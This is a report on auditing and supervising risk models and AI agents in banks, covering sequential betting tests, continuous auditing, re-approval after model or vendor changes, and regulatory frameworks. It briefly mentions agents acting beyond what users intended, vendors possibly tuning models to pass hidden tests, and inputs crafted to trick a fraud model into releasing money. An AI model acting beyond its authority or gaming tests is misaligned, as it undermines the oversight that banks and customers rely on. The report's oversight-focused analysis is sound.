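Most statistical tests are valid only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the results once, but an auditor who samples payments every day will want to look every day. Suppose an auditor runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on new data each month. Even if nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). With daily tests, it reaches 79% within 30 days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) identifies this as a basic problem in continuous monitoring of systems that make risk decisions.

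Statisticians have solved this problem with an imaginary gambler, who starts with £1 and bets that the model is worse than the bank claims. Before each case, the gambler chooses a bet that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the gambler's money does not grow on average, whichever bets the gambler chooses. The money also can't fall below zero, so the chance that it ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20. If the chance were higher, those wins alone would bring the average above £1.

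The auditor therefore raises the alarm when the gambler has £20. The total risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the auditor checks the gambler's money after every case and never stops testing. To limit the risk to 1%, the auditor waits until the gambler has £100.

Suppose the bank claims that at most 0.1% of its released payments are wrong, and the auditor suspects the rate is 0.5%. Each wrong payment in the sample multiplies the gambler's money by 5 (0.5% divided by 0.1%). Each correct one multiplies it by about 0.996 (99.5% divided by 99.9%). If exactly 0.1% of payments are wrong, the gains and losses cancel out on average.

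| Payments checked | Wrong so far | Gambler's money |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | £0.67 |
| 200 | 1 | £2.25 |
| 300 | 2 | £7.56 |
| 400 | 3 | £25.42 (alarm) |

If the true rate is 0.5%, the test takes about 740 to 1,140 payments on average to raise an alarm. An auditor who checks 60 a day would need 12 to 19 days, by which time the fault would have cost £18 million to £29 million. The test therefore cannot replace management's ten-minute alarm, but it can detect faults that alarm misses, such as one that leaves the number of held payments unchanged.

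*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to company accounts, where the auditor wants to know what share of the total money is misstated. In effect, one gambler bets against each possible share, from 0% to 100%. When a gambler wins enough, the auditor rules out that share. The auditor stops checking once the remaining shares are close enough together, for instance within five percentage points.

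In their simulations, auditors who selected transactions by value narrowed the range faster than those who gave every transaction an equal chance of selection. The advantage was greatest when a few transactions held most of the money. The mathematical guarantee does not depend on the simulations, but the savings in real accounts might differ from the simulated ones. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers helped fund the work.

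The same method can test for discrimination. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023), the gambler bets that a model gives different average scores to two groups. For each pair of people, one from each group, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ × (first score − second score), where λ is the size and direction of the bet. The gambler sets λ using only earlier pairs. Halving the gap between the average scores roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it.

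Chugg and colleagues compared betting with a conventional test repeated on each new batch of data, using datasets on credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. Without a correction for the repetition, the conventional test raised far too many false alarms. In the few cases where it found unfairness sooner than betting, its false-alarm rate was above 50%. With a correction, it was usually slower than betting. These were benchmark datasets, not a bank's live decisions. Their fairness standard also compares people with the same true outcome, such as those who repaid, so a lender would have to wait for that outcome.

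Betting detects a fault more slowly when the model has worked well for a long time beforehand. If 0.1% of payments are wrong during the first 2,000 checks, the gambler will typically have less than 1p left. Once the fault begins, the alarm takes about 1,900 further checks, compared with 740 for a gambler who still had £1. Auditors can start a new gambler every month, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

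Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, used both approaches on models that predict which US homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, which can make a sound model look faulty. Xu's main test therefore uses only which loans borrowers repay each month, not how many. Between 2016 and 2025, the test statistic stayed below the threshold of 20 both for a model that Xu retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. A second rule, which starts afresh each month, detected in April 2018 that the unchanged model's scores had become less informative. That rule guarantees only that false alarms are at least 20 months apart on average.

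Xu also found that most of the monthly variation in a standard accuracy measure came from chance and from changes in the loans and the number of repayments. Simulations that held the link between scores and repayments constant reproduced 78% of the variation up to 2015 and 70% afterwards. A bank would therefore waste a lot of time if it investigated every dip in the measure.

### Continuous auditing since AT&T

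Continuous auditing is internal audit's independent, automated testing of controls and decisions at short intervals. AT&T Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, built one of the first systems, for use by the company's internal auditors. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; first published in 1991) described it as a response to the difficulty of auditing large paperless systems.

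In *CPAS/CCM experiences*, Vasarhelyi (1996) explained how the audited system sent copies of its management reports to a separate computer that belonged to the auditors. That computer extracted figures, such as the number of bills and their total value, and compared them with expected levels. It also tested relationships between figures. For example, the amount billed should equal the invoices received, minus those that failed checks, adjusted for any change in the invoices held back.

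The system had several levels of alarm. The lowest reported faults in the audit system itself. Others alerted the billing managers, called in the auditors, or warned top management of a crisis. Tests that auditors would normally have run once a year could now run every day.

AT&T tried the prototype on two very large financial systems. Vasarhelyi judged that it cost more to set up than a traditional audit but allowed a deeper and more reliable examination. He was assessing a system he had helped develop, without a controlled comparison. He also warned that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set good alarm thresholds, which is still a problem for banks whose models change often.

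Thirty-five years after the first paper, many audit teams still make limited use of data. In AuditBoard's *2025 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2025), 92% of heads of internal audit named data analytics as the most important technology skill for the future, but only 28% of audit functions reported high or advanced use. The IIA's *The Evolution of Data Analytics in Internal Audit* (2026) found that teams were making progress and widening their coverage but still lacked data and skills. These surveys cover many industries, and banks may be ahead of the average.

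Shrinking budgets are one obstacle to starting continuous auditing, because most of the cost comes before the first useful result. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal audit is being asked to do more with less* (2026) found that the share of audit functions with budget cuts rose from 11% to 19% between 2024 and 2025.

Crowe describes bank audit teams that monitor sanctions alerts, decisions on money-laundering alerts and the speed of reports to the authorities, often with daily updates. It reports that many financial firms are exploring or developing such systems, but that is not evidence that the systems find more faults. A bank could gather that evidence by recording when each fault began, when the continuous test detected it, and when the next scheduled audit would have taken place.

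### Keeping audit's tests separate from management's

Continuous monitoring is management's ongoing measurement of a system. It may use the same data and even the same code as continuous auditing, but Compact's *Continuous auditing continuous monitoring* describes it as management's responsibility and part of the firm's internal controls. The difference matters most when an alarm sounds, because management has to stop the system and auditors then have to check whether it was stopped.

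At the invented bank, management runs the ten-minute alarm. Each night, internal audit checks that it worked all day, that nobody changed its threshold without approval, and that the model stopped every time the alarm sounded. If the auditors ran the alarm, they would have to report to the board on their own work after a failure.

In Crowe's approach, internal auditors watch daily dashboards, with many of the same indicators that the first and second lines use, and investigate when a figure crosses a threshold. This can help auditors decide what to examine next. But managers may start to rely on the auditors' dashboards and pay less attention to their own.

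Auditors can use management's dashboards for leads, but they need to check the figures before relying on them. An auditor who copied the filtered feed of Citigroup's second monitoring team would have missed nearly all the suspension alerts. AT&T's first design had a similar limitation, because it worked from copies of management's reports. Vasarhelyi planned a later stage with audit modules inside the audited system, which would give auditors better data but could slow the system down.

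A sensible compromise is for auditors to recalculate a few important figures from the original records. For example, they might count the held payments for one randomly chosen day each week and compare the total with the dashboard. They should have read-only access to the records.

The IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect on January 9, 2025, do not require continuous auditing. In the text AuditBoard quotes, the head of internal audit "must strive to ensure" that the function has the technology it needs, which allows for small teams with small budgets. The Standards are stricter about independence. Internal audit may rely on other teams' work, but must document why and remains responsible for its conclusions. If an auditor was responsible for an activity within the past 12 months, the Standards presume that the auditor can't assess it objectively.

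Under that last rule, if management adopts an auditor's automated test as a control, the auditor should not audit that control for at least a year. This is awkward in a small team, where the auditor may be the only person who understands the test. Management could write its own version instead, which costs more but also gives the bank two independent results to compare.

The audit tool also needs to be checked. An auditor who did not build it can plant errors in a copy of the data and count how many the tool finds. By the same arithmetic as for any other sample, a tool that finds all 60 planted errors probably has a true miss rate below 5% for errors of that kind. The Standards require an outside assessment of the whole audit function at least every five years, but a tool that changes monthly needs a new test after each change.

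The IIA's AI Auditing Framework, updated in 2024, is voluntary guidance on how a firm governs AI, how management runs it and how internal audit examines it. Auditors can use it to plan their questions, but it does not set an acceptable error rate or sample size for a particular model, so they have to justify those themselves.

### What AI adds to the audit, and who checks it

Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, reports that 90% of audit teams now use AI in some way and 77% include assessments of AI in their audit plans. Davison (2026), in *Most audit teams lack strategic adoption and application of AI*, reports on a Gartner poll of 743 audit professionals, which found that 93% used AI but only 38% had an AI strategy. Most used generative AI for isolated tasks, such as preparing for an audit or drafting its findings.

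These figures do not show that audits have improved. Markovic (2026) reported in *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet* that only 15% of teams had structured uses for AI and 54% of heads of internal audit did not measure its value. Using AI for drafting saves time but does not help a bank find a faulty fraud model.

AI could extend testing to checks that fixed rules cannot handle. A language model can read every note that analysts write about held payments and flag those in which the reason does not support the decision. It can also compare thousands of supplier contracts and list those without a right to suspend the service. Previously, auditors could review only a sample of these documents.

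banking.vision's *Internal auditing and the use of AI* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, argues that the model's output provides hypotheses, while findings need evidence that a third party can reproduce. It warns that generative AI writes convincing sentences even when the evidence is weak. An auditor should therefore be able to trace each statement in a report back to an original document, and should record the model's version and the instructions it received.

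Auditors need to check some of the cases that the AI passes, as well as those it flags. Suppose an AI reads the notes on 10,000 held payments and flags 300 as poorly reasoned. Auditors read all 300 and agree that 120 are bad. They also read a random sample of 300 from the 9,700 notes that the AI passed, and find three bad ones. That suggests the AI missed about 97 bad notes, and with 95% confidence it missed fewer than about 250. Without the random sample, the auditors might have reported 120 bad notes when the true number was probably closer to 220.

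Shekhar and colleagues offer a more efficient way to combine the two. An AI system scores every transaction, and auditors check a random selection by hand. The more closely the scores match the auditors' results, the more the method relies on them. In simulations, accurate scores greatly reduced how many transactions auditors had to check. When the scores were poor, auditors had to check about as many as they would have without AI. The conclusion was valid in both cases, so the bank does not have to trust the AI in advance.

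This guarantee holds only if people judge the sampled cases correctly. Auditors, like payment reviewers, should record their own judgement before they see the AI's score, or the sample may make the AI look better than it is. Analysts who know an AI reads their notes may learn which phrases it accepts, so the bank has to keep sampling at random for as long as it uses the tool.

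## How can an approval stay valid when the model keeps changing?

An audit result, like a validator's approval, applies only to the tested version of the model. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that approval assumes a validated version will do the same thing, given the same inputs, until a controlled change replaces it. A controlled change is one that the firm knows about and approves before it takes effect. This assumption was fair for a scoring formula that a bank revised every few years, but it is much weaker when staff retrain a model every month, or when a supplier hosts the model and can replace it.

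### What can change after approval

When a bank retrains a model, it keeps the code and fits it to newer data, so the result can look like the same model. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) tested this with a simple credit model that used five facts about each applicant. Han fitted one version to 5,808 past records and a second to 7,745, then ran both on 1,937 applications that neither had used. Their accuracy scores were almost identical, at 0.7901 and 0.7899, but 23 decisions changed. One applicant's risk estimate fell from 0.558 to 0.549, below the 0.55 cut-off, which changed a refusal to a referral for further review.

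All 23 applicants had started very close to a cut-off. They were 1.2% of the total, and the same share of the invented bank's payments would be about 12,000 a day. Some of the new decisions may have been better, but a validator who compared only the accuracy scores would not have known that any decisions had changed.

Other changes do not alter the model. Staff can move a threshold, as Citigroup did with its price control, edit the written instructions (the prompt) that a language model receives, or give an AI agent a new tool. If an agent that drafts refunds gains access to the payment system, it can move money. The data can change too. A new supplier might count bonuses as income when the old one did not, which would make the same applicant appear to earn more.

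Rearranging agents can matter as much as replacing the model. Han gave the same small language model 32 invented cases on credit, trading, money laundering and investment portfolios. In one arrangement, a single agent decided. In the other, ten agents passed reports along a chain to a final decision-maker. With randomness switched off, each arrangement gave the same decisions every time, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. Han had designed the agents' roles, which partly explains the direction of the differences, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen at a bank. It is still a good reason to approve the whole arrangement, not just the model.

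### Two Sigma: four years with an open door

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses models to forecast securities prices and trades on the forecasts. In January 2025 it settled an SEC case about weak controls on those models. The SEC found that the firm kept some parameters of its live trading models in a database that developers could freely edit. A developer could therefore change how a model traded without going through the checks that applied to its code.

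Two Sigma employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not address it until August 2023. By then, according to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), a developer, Jian Wu, had secretly altered at least 14 models over 21 months. The SEC alleges that Wu made the models effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, told the firm that the forecasts were original, and earned millions of dollars in bonuses as a result. Prosecutors have also brought criminal charges. A court has yet to decide on the allegations.

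The changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended. They cost some clients at least $165 million, or about $8 million a month. The firm repaid these losses and also paid $90 million in penalties.

Restricting who could edit the database would have cost very little by comparison, and the firm had 32 months to do it between recognising the weakness and the first alleged change. A nightly comparison of the live parameters with the approved ones would have revealed each alteration by the next morning. Comparing the models' forecasts with one another might also have exposed the copying, even if nobody had checked the database.

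### Which changes should trigger a new approval?

Many firms validate important models on a fixed schedule, such as once a year. If a model changes in February and the next validation is in December, it may run for ten months in a form that nobody has approved. If the model has not changed, the December validation may repeat much of the previous year's work.

Neither of two recent US regulatory texts requires approval after every model change. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other regulators in April 2026, includes the frequency and scope of changes among the factors that affect when to validate a model. The OCC (2025) told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. The 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI or agents.

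Han argues that firms should renew an agent's authority whenever the underlying model, the arrangement of agents or the vendor's controls change. The invented bank might use a scheme like this:

| Change | Check before live use | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer data | Run both versions on the same payments and read a sample of the changed decisions | A validator, or the original committee if more than 1% of decisions change |
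| New threshold | Count the decisions that would change and add up their value | The model's owner and a validator |
| New data source | Compare old and new data for the same customers | A validator |
| Edited prompt | Run fixed test cases, including attempts to trick the model | A second engineer, plus a validator if any decision changes |
| New tool or wider powers for an agent | Test what the agent could do with them, including by mistake | The original committee |
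| Vendor update | Run fixed test cases on the new version | A validator |
| Software repair that should not affect decisions | Confirm that no test decision changes | The engineer on duty |

A change in how a model is used should also require a new approval. On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may classify its AI by the potential consequences, how much power to act the bank gives it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. On that basis, an agent that used to recommend refunds and now pays them needs a new approval even if none of its files have changed.

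The scheme has to fit the staff time available, or staff will find ways around it. Suppose the bank changes the fraud model and its surrounding software 100 times a year, and a full validation takes 200 hours. Fully validating every change would take 20,000 hours, or about 13 people's full-time work. If 5 changes need a full validation, 20 need a day's work each, and 75 need half an hour each to read automatic test results, the total is about 1,180 hours, which one person can manage.

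Sorting changes this way gives people an incentive to describe them as minor. Internal auditors can check a sample of the 75, but they should also take the list of changes from the server logs and match each one to an approval, because the bank's register contains only the changes that somebody chose to record.

Small changes also add up. If each monthly retraining alters 1.2% of decisions, as in Han's experiment, up to 14% could differ from the approved version's after a year. With a trigger of 2%, none of the 12 retrainings would need the committee's approval. The bank should compare each new version with the last fully validated one, as well as with last month's. It should also validate the model by a set date even if no change reaches the trigger, because customers and criminals change even when the software does not.

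### Fingerprints and fixed test cases

The simplest way for a bank to detect changes to files on its own computers is to compare their fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character in the file produces a different fingerprint. The bank records the fingerprint of everything it approved, including the model, thresholds, prompts, list of tools and code that prepares the inputs. A program then recalculates the fingerprints on every server each hour and reports any that do not match the recorded ones.

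At Knight Capital, comparing the live files' fingerprints with the approved ones would have shown before trading began that one of eight servers was running different code. The check might have failed at Two Sigma if the list of files had left out the parameter database, so the list needs checking too. People who can edit the live files should not be able to edit the approved fingerprints.

Fingerprints show that a file changed but not whether the change affects any decisions. To check this, the bank can keep a fixed set of past cases, run them through the live system every day and compare each decision with the approved one. It has to choose the cases carefully. A random set of 32 applications would have had a 68% chance of missing all the changed decisions in Han's retrained credit model, and the bank would have needed about 250 to reduce that chance to 5%. Since all the changed decisions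 were near a cut-off, a much smaller set of borderline applications would probably have worked as well.

The best test cases for the fraud model are payments that it held. The invented fault releases half of them, so a test with only ten such payments has about a one in 1,000 chance of missing it. A larger set would cover other faults, and the bank could run it often. Running 500 test payments every hour would add only 12,000 a day to the million that the model already handles. The extra load is worth accepting because the invented fault costs £62,500 an hour.

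The test should begin with the raw data, because a bank that feeds stored inputs directly into the model will miss faults in how those inputs are prepared, like the one at Equifax. The test set also needs cases with different correct answers. In another of Han's experiments, a small language model gave the same decisions every time it ran because it approved all 32 credit applications, including 12 that the older credit model had refused.

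### When the vendor replaces the model

A bank cannot use fingerprints to check a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's computers. The bank knows the model's name but does not have its file.

To see how updates affect decisions, Han ran the 32 invented cases on four successive releases of Claude Opus, a commercial language model from Anthropic, over 185 days. The cases and instructions stayed the same, and each case ran three times on each release. The second release gave the same usual decision as the first in all 32 cases, and the third and fourth each did so in 29. All the changed decisions were more cautious, such as holding a share instead of buying it.

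The third and fourth releases had the same total but did not change the same cases. A bank that tracked only the percentage of matches would have missed this difference, so it needs to compare results case by case.

Anthropic also withdrew a control that the tests relied on. Temperature controls how much randomness a language model uses in choosing its words. Setting it to zero makes repeated answers more consistent, but Claude Opus 5 now rejects requests with that setting. A bank that had made temperature zero a condition of its approval could no longer meet that condition.

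Three of the 32 cases changed, and with such a small sample, the true share for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 25%. Han compared releases with different dates, so the study does not show that a vendor secretly altered a version it had promised to leave alone. But the releases came about two months apart on average, so if a bank takes three months to validate one, the vendor will usually have released another before the bank finishes.

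### What to ask for in the contract

A bank has the most bargaining power before it signs, and four clauses would help to keep its approval valid.

The contract should require the vendor to give notice of changes, for example 60 days before a new release replaces the old one. It should define a change broadly, because a vendor can alter a model's answers through hidden instructions, safety filters or default settings without giving the model a new name. The definition should also include the withdrawal of settings such as temperature.

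The bank can also ask for frozen versions, which the vendor promises to keep available and unchanged until an agreed date. This lets the bank decide when to switch, though the vendor may charge for it. Everything around a frozen model can still change, and Han found that even a dated release of a smaller Claude model gave one different answer in 320 runs with temperature at zero.

With test access, the bank can run its own cases on a new release before any customer depends on it. It should ask to keep some access to the old release after the switch, so it can investigate complaints about earlier decisions.

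Audit rights let the bank, or someone it appoints, inspect the vendor's records and controls. An auditor might check whether the vendor's log has an entry matching each date on which the bank's test results changed. If an entry is missing, either the log is incomplete or something changed without the vendor noticing. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires rights of access, inspection and audit in contracts for technology that supports a bank's critical or important functions. That makes it harder for a vendor to refuse, but the right is of little use unless the bank has someone who can interpret the findings. Several banks can share the cost by auditing the same vendor together.

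Small banks may get only the standard terms, particularly in markets with few vendors. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 and found that two systems evaluated 78% to 90% of all automated credit decisions each year. More than a third of lenders sent over 99% of their automated decisions to one provider. A lender that depends on one of these systems can't easily threaten to leave, though the data do not show whether updates to the systems caused any problems.

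### Testing from outside, and delegating less

If the vendor refuses, the bank can still test the model's behaviour. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, and says that sound practice includes monitoring vendor models and comparing their output with real outcomes. The bank can run its fixed cases every hour, record the version name returned with each answer, and rerun any case whose answer changes to rule out ordinary variation. It can also change one fact at a time to find problems, such as a decision that changes when only the applicant's name does.

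Outside tests can contradict a vendor's claims about its own product. Ren and colleagues describe HindsightBench, a test that shows, hides or shifts the date on monthly economic data to find out what a model learned in training. For models from 2026, knowledge ended three to six months earlier than the vendors had stated. A bank that relied on the stated date might wrongly assume that a model's knowledge included a recent rule change.

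These tests can show that behaviour changed but rarely why, and they cannot detect changes in types of cases that the bank did not include. The bank should keep its test cases confidential and send them among ordinary requests, so that the vendor cannot tune the model to pass them.

If a vendor withholds the model or the settings needed to reproduce a result, Han argues that a firm should delegate less to it or run a model on its own computers. For example, the agent could recommend refunds for an employee to approve, though busy employees may approve almost everything. Running a model locally lets the bank keep every version it has used, but the bank must then maintain the model and may have to accept a weaker one. Han's local experiments used only small models, so they do not show how much performance a bank would give up.

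The argument is most convincing for decisions such as refusing a mortgage, where the applicant may ask for an explanation months later. It is weaker for an agent that refunds up to £20, because the bank can cap the total refunded and correct mistakes cheaply. A reproducible decision can also still be a bad one, as with the model that approved every application.

### What waiting costs

The main objection to frequent re-approval is that it delays improvements and security fixes. Han accepts that preserving evidence makes a firm slower and less flexible, but does not measure by how much.

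Suppose an update to the invented bank's model would prevent an extra £50,000 of fraud a day. Delaying it three days for review would then cost £150,000. A fault like the one in the invented example costs £1.5 million if it runs for a day, so a review that catches every such fault saves money only if more than one update in ten contains one. If an alarm would stop the fault after ten minutes, the fault would cost £10,400, and the review would cost more than it saves even if every update were faulty.

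A bank that can stop a model quickly can safely approve changes to it quickly, but only if its alarms can detect the faults those changes might cause. A change that makes a lender wrongly refuse slightly more applicants would not set off any alarm for months, so it needs a longer review.

Security fixes are more urgent because criminals may already be using the weakness. If they discover that a certain phrase in a payment reference makes the fraud model release the money, the bank should not wait three weeks for a committee to review the repair. Freezing a model version can make this worse because its weaknesses remain, so the contract should say whether the vendor will repair old versions.

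When the need is urgent, the Federal Reserve's guidance allows a bank to use a covered model before validation is complete, with controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. The hypothetical bank could install the repair at once, run its fixed test cases within the hour, lower the maximum payment the model may release on its own, and finish validation within ten days.

Staff under pressure will be tempted to call ordinary changes urgent. Internal auditors can count how many changes took the emergency route and how many of those were validated on time. If 30 of the year's 100 changes were emergencies and 12 of those were never validated, the bank has been running unapproved models.

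## What do financial supervisors ask firms to show?

Supervisors, like internal auditors, can discover that a bank has been running unapproved models. Their powers to respond depend on the country, the type of model and sometimes the size of the bank. The table compares the main texts that apply to models in live use.

| Authority and text | What it asks about live use | Does it bind? | Whom or what it covers | From when |
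|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banking agencies, model risk guidance | Monitoring, validation, comparison of results with outcomes | No | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets; no generative AI or agents | April 17, 2026 |
| OCC, framework for examiners | Monitoring, testing, records, internal audit | No | National banks, mostly their generative AI and agents | November 4, 2026 |
| FINRA, yearly oversight report | Tracking what agents do, human approval where needed | The report doesn't; the rules on supervision do | US brokers | December 2025 |
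| PRA, statement SS1/23 | A list of models, independent validation, monitoring, a responsible senior manager | An expectation, not a rule | UK banks that use their own models to calculate capital | May 17, 2024; amended April 2026 |
| FCA, good and poor practice | Good results for customers, accountability, resilience | The examples don't; the rules behind them do | Firms the FCA regulates | October 19, 2026 |
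| OSFI (Canada's banking supervisor), guideline E-23 | A list of models, risk ratings, validation, monitoring | An expectation, not a law | Federally regulated banks and insurers; all AI | May 1, 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Documentation, logs, human oversight, monitoring | Yes, with fines | AI that scores individuals' credit; not fraud detection | December 2, 2027 |
| MAS (Singapore's central bank), proposed AI guidelines | A list of AI uses, testing, monitoring, control of changes | An expectation, not a law | All financial institutions; all AI | 12 months after the final text, as proposed |
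| APRA (Australia's banking supervisor), standard CPS 230 | Tested controls, limits on disruption, incident reports | Yes | Banks, insurers and pension funds; any technology | July 1, 2025 |

Supervisors differ in how far they expect banks to follow non-binding guidance. The PRA and OSFI expect banks to follow theirs, and a bank that ignores it can expect closer supervision and perhaps a demand to hold more capital. The US banking agencies have said they won't criticise banks merely for departing from their guidance.

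The rules are just as uneven in which models they cover. The AI Act's credit-scoring category includes a model that scores 200 loan applicants a day but not the hypothetical fraud model, which decides on a million payments a day. In Britain, SS1/23 covers the fraud model only if the bank has permission to calculate its capital with its own models. In Canada, E-23 will cover it at any federally regulated bank.

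### The United States replaces its model guidance

From 2011, American banks built their model risk management around guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for a review of every model at least once a year and for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people with enough independence and influence to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, emphasises tailoring the approach to each bank's size, complexity and use of models.

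The OCC issued the same guidance with its own bulletin. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency rescinded the 2011 text, its examiners' booklet on models, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. The new guidance still discusses validation, monitoring and comparing predictions with outcomes. But it sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism".

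If the invented bank never checked whether the payments its fraud model released turned out to be fraudulent, an examiner couldn't criticise it for departing from the guidance, but could still argue that the practice is unsafe or breaks a law. That argument is easier to make if the losses are large. The invented fault costs £1.5 million in a day, which is small for a bank with $50 billion in assets, but £45 million in a month.

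The OCC has revised its enforcement policy to concentrate on issues that materially affect a bank's soundness or its compliance with the law, so the size of a problem now matters more. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* explains that the OCC may act against a large or complex bank for practices that would not lead to similar action against a community bank.

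The guidance also defines a model narrowly, as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to data. This leaves out simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The definition covers the invented fraud model but would not have covered Knight's order router or Citigroup's order screen. Brokers have to control such systems under the market access rule instead. A bank that relied on its list of models to decide what to test could overlook the ordinary software around them. The PRA reduces this risk by asking banks to consider applying parts of SS1/23 to complex rule-based methods that materially affect their decisions.

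The US guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, particularly banks' use of AI. Such a request collects comments from banks and the public and can lead to new guidance, but it does not itself specify what evidence a bank should keep.

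### What OCC examiners may ask about an agent

The OCC addressed part of this gap in November with a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for what the law calls artificial intelligence, so the term includes ordinary systems. The OCC says in a footnote that the framework applies more to generative AI and agents because the April guidance covers other models. It also discloses that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

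Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Many banks will probably do so anyway, since it is the best available guide to what examiners might ask.

The framework has 16 components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. The last column applies them to the invented bank's refund agent, which pays back victims of fraud.

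| Pillar | What examiners consider | What the invented bank could show |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may take | A list of permitted actions, such as refunds up to £1,000 without approval |
| Risk | What happens if an action is wrong | The most the agent could lose in a day, and how much of it the bank could recover |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | The payment system's record of refunds it blocked |
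| Oversight | Who watches the agent and who is accountable | The manager's name, and how quickly staff answered each alarm |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Results of a timed drill, including the switch to manual refunds |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Test results, records, checks on the vendor and an internal audit report |

Morrison Foerster explains that, for the first pillar, a bank may document what an agent is for, what it is not for, who can use it, which data and systems it may access, and when a person must review or suspend it. An auditor can check such a document against the access logs. If the bank permits the refund agent to access four systems and the logs show that it accessed five, either the document or the access is wrong.

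On monitoring, the framework covers both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. An average can hide a serious fault. Suppose the refund agent makes 2,000 refunds a day and for ten minutes sends every one to the same criminal's account. About 14 of the month's 60,000 refunds would be wrong, which would raise the monthly error rate by only about 0.02 percentage points. An alarm on the number of refunds to one account would sound within minutes.

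Under the framework, the rigour, frequency and independence of testing depend on how much the use matters. A vendor's bug that misspells customers' names may need only a developer's check, while a change to the refund limit calls for a check by someone outside the development team. The OCC's own example is a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

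The OCC groups documentation, testing, vendor risk and internal audit under assurance. Auditors of the refund agent might start with reports to the board. According to Morrison Foerster, these may include significant changes, control exceptions, incidents and customer compensation, so the auditors can pick several incidents from the bank's logs and check whether the directors were told about them.

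Almost every suggestion in the framework uses "may" or "could", so a bank can ignore them all without breaking any standard. It also can't be sure that following every suggestion would be enough.

FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond what the user intended, and that their many-step tasks can be hard to trace afterwards. It suggested that firms monitor which systems an agent can reach, track its actions and decide where a person must approve them. The report created no new duties, but FINRA's existing rules require a broker to supervise its business, whether an employee or an agent does the work.

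### Britain relies on existing rules and named managers

The PRA's SS1/23 is closer to the old American approach. Banks should list their models, rank them by importance, have independent staff validate them, and monitor them in use. They must also name a senior manager responsible for the whole arrangement. British regulators can fine senior managers personally if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

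The FCA has no equivalent text for models. The law firm BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* explained in December 2025 that British regulators have resisted calls for an AI rulebook and rely on rules that apply to any technology. The most important of these for customers is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers. A lender has to know what happened to the people its model refused, so showing that the model passed validation isn't enough to satisfy the Duty.

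Firms found it hard to tell what such general rules meant for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) reports that the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance followed the MPs' criticism. The review made seven recommendations, but according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the Consumer Duty and the regime for senior managers will not change.

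The FCA published its practical guidance on October 19 in *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, its talks with industry and its AI Lab, where firms try out AI with the regulator's help. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the guidance mainly covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham expects more scrutiny and advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the FCA's examples and prepare evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations.

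For the invented fraud model, the first subject would probably be the hardest. The bank could truthfully report that 99% of the million payments go through without a hold, even if the model delays one in ten payments from customers over 80 (2,000 of 20,000). The bank would discover this only by breaking the figures down by age. On accountability, it could show which manager set the model's limits and what that manager did after the last alarm. On resilience, its evidence might include a record of the previous model taking over during a test.

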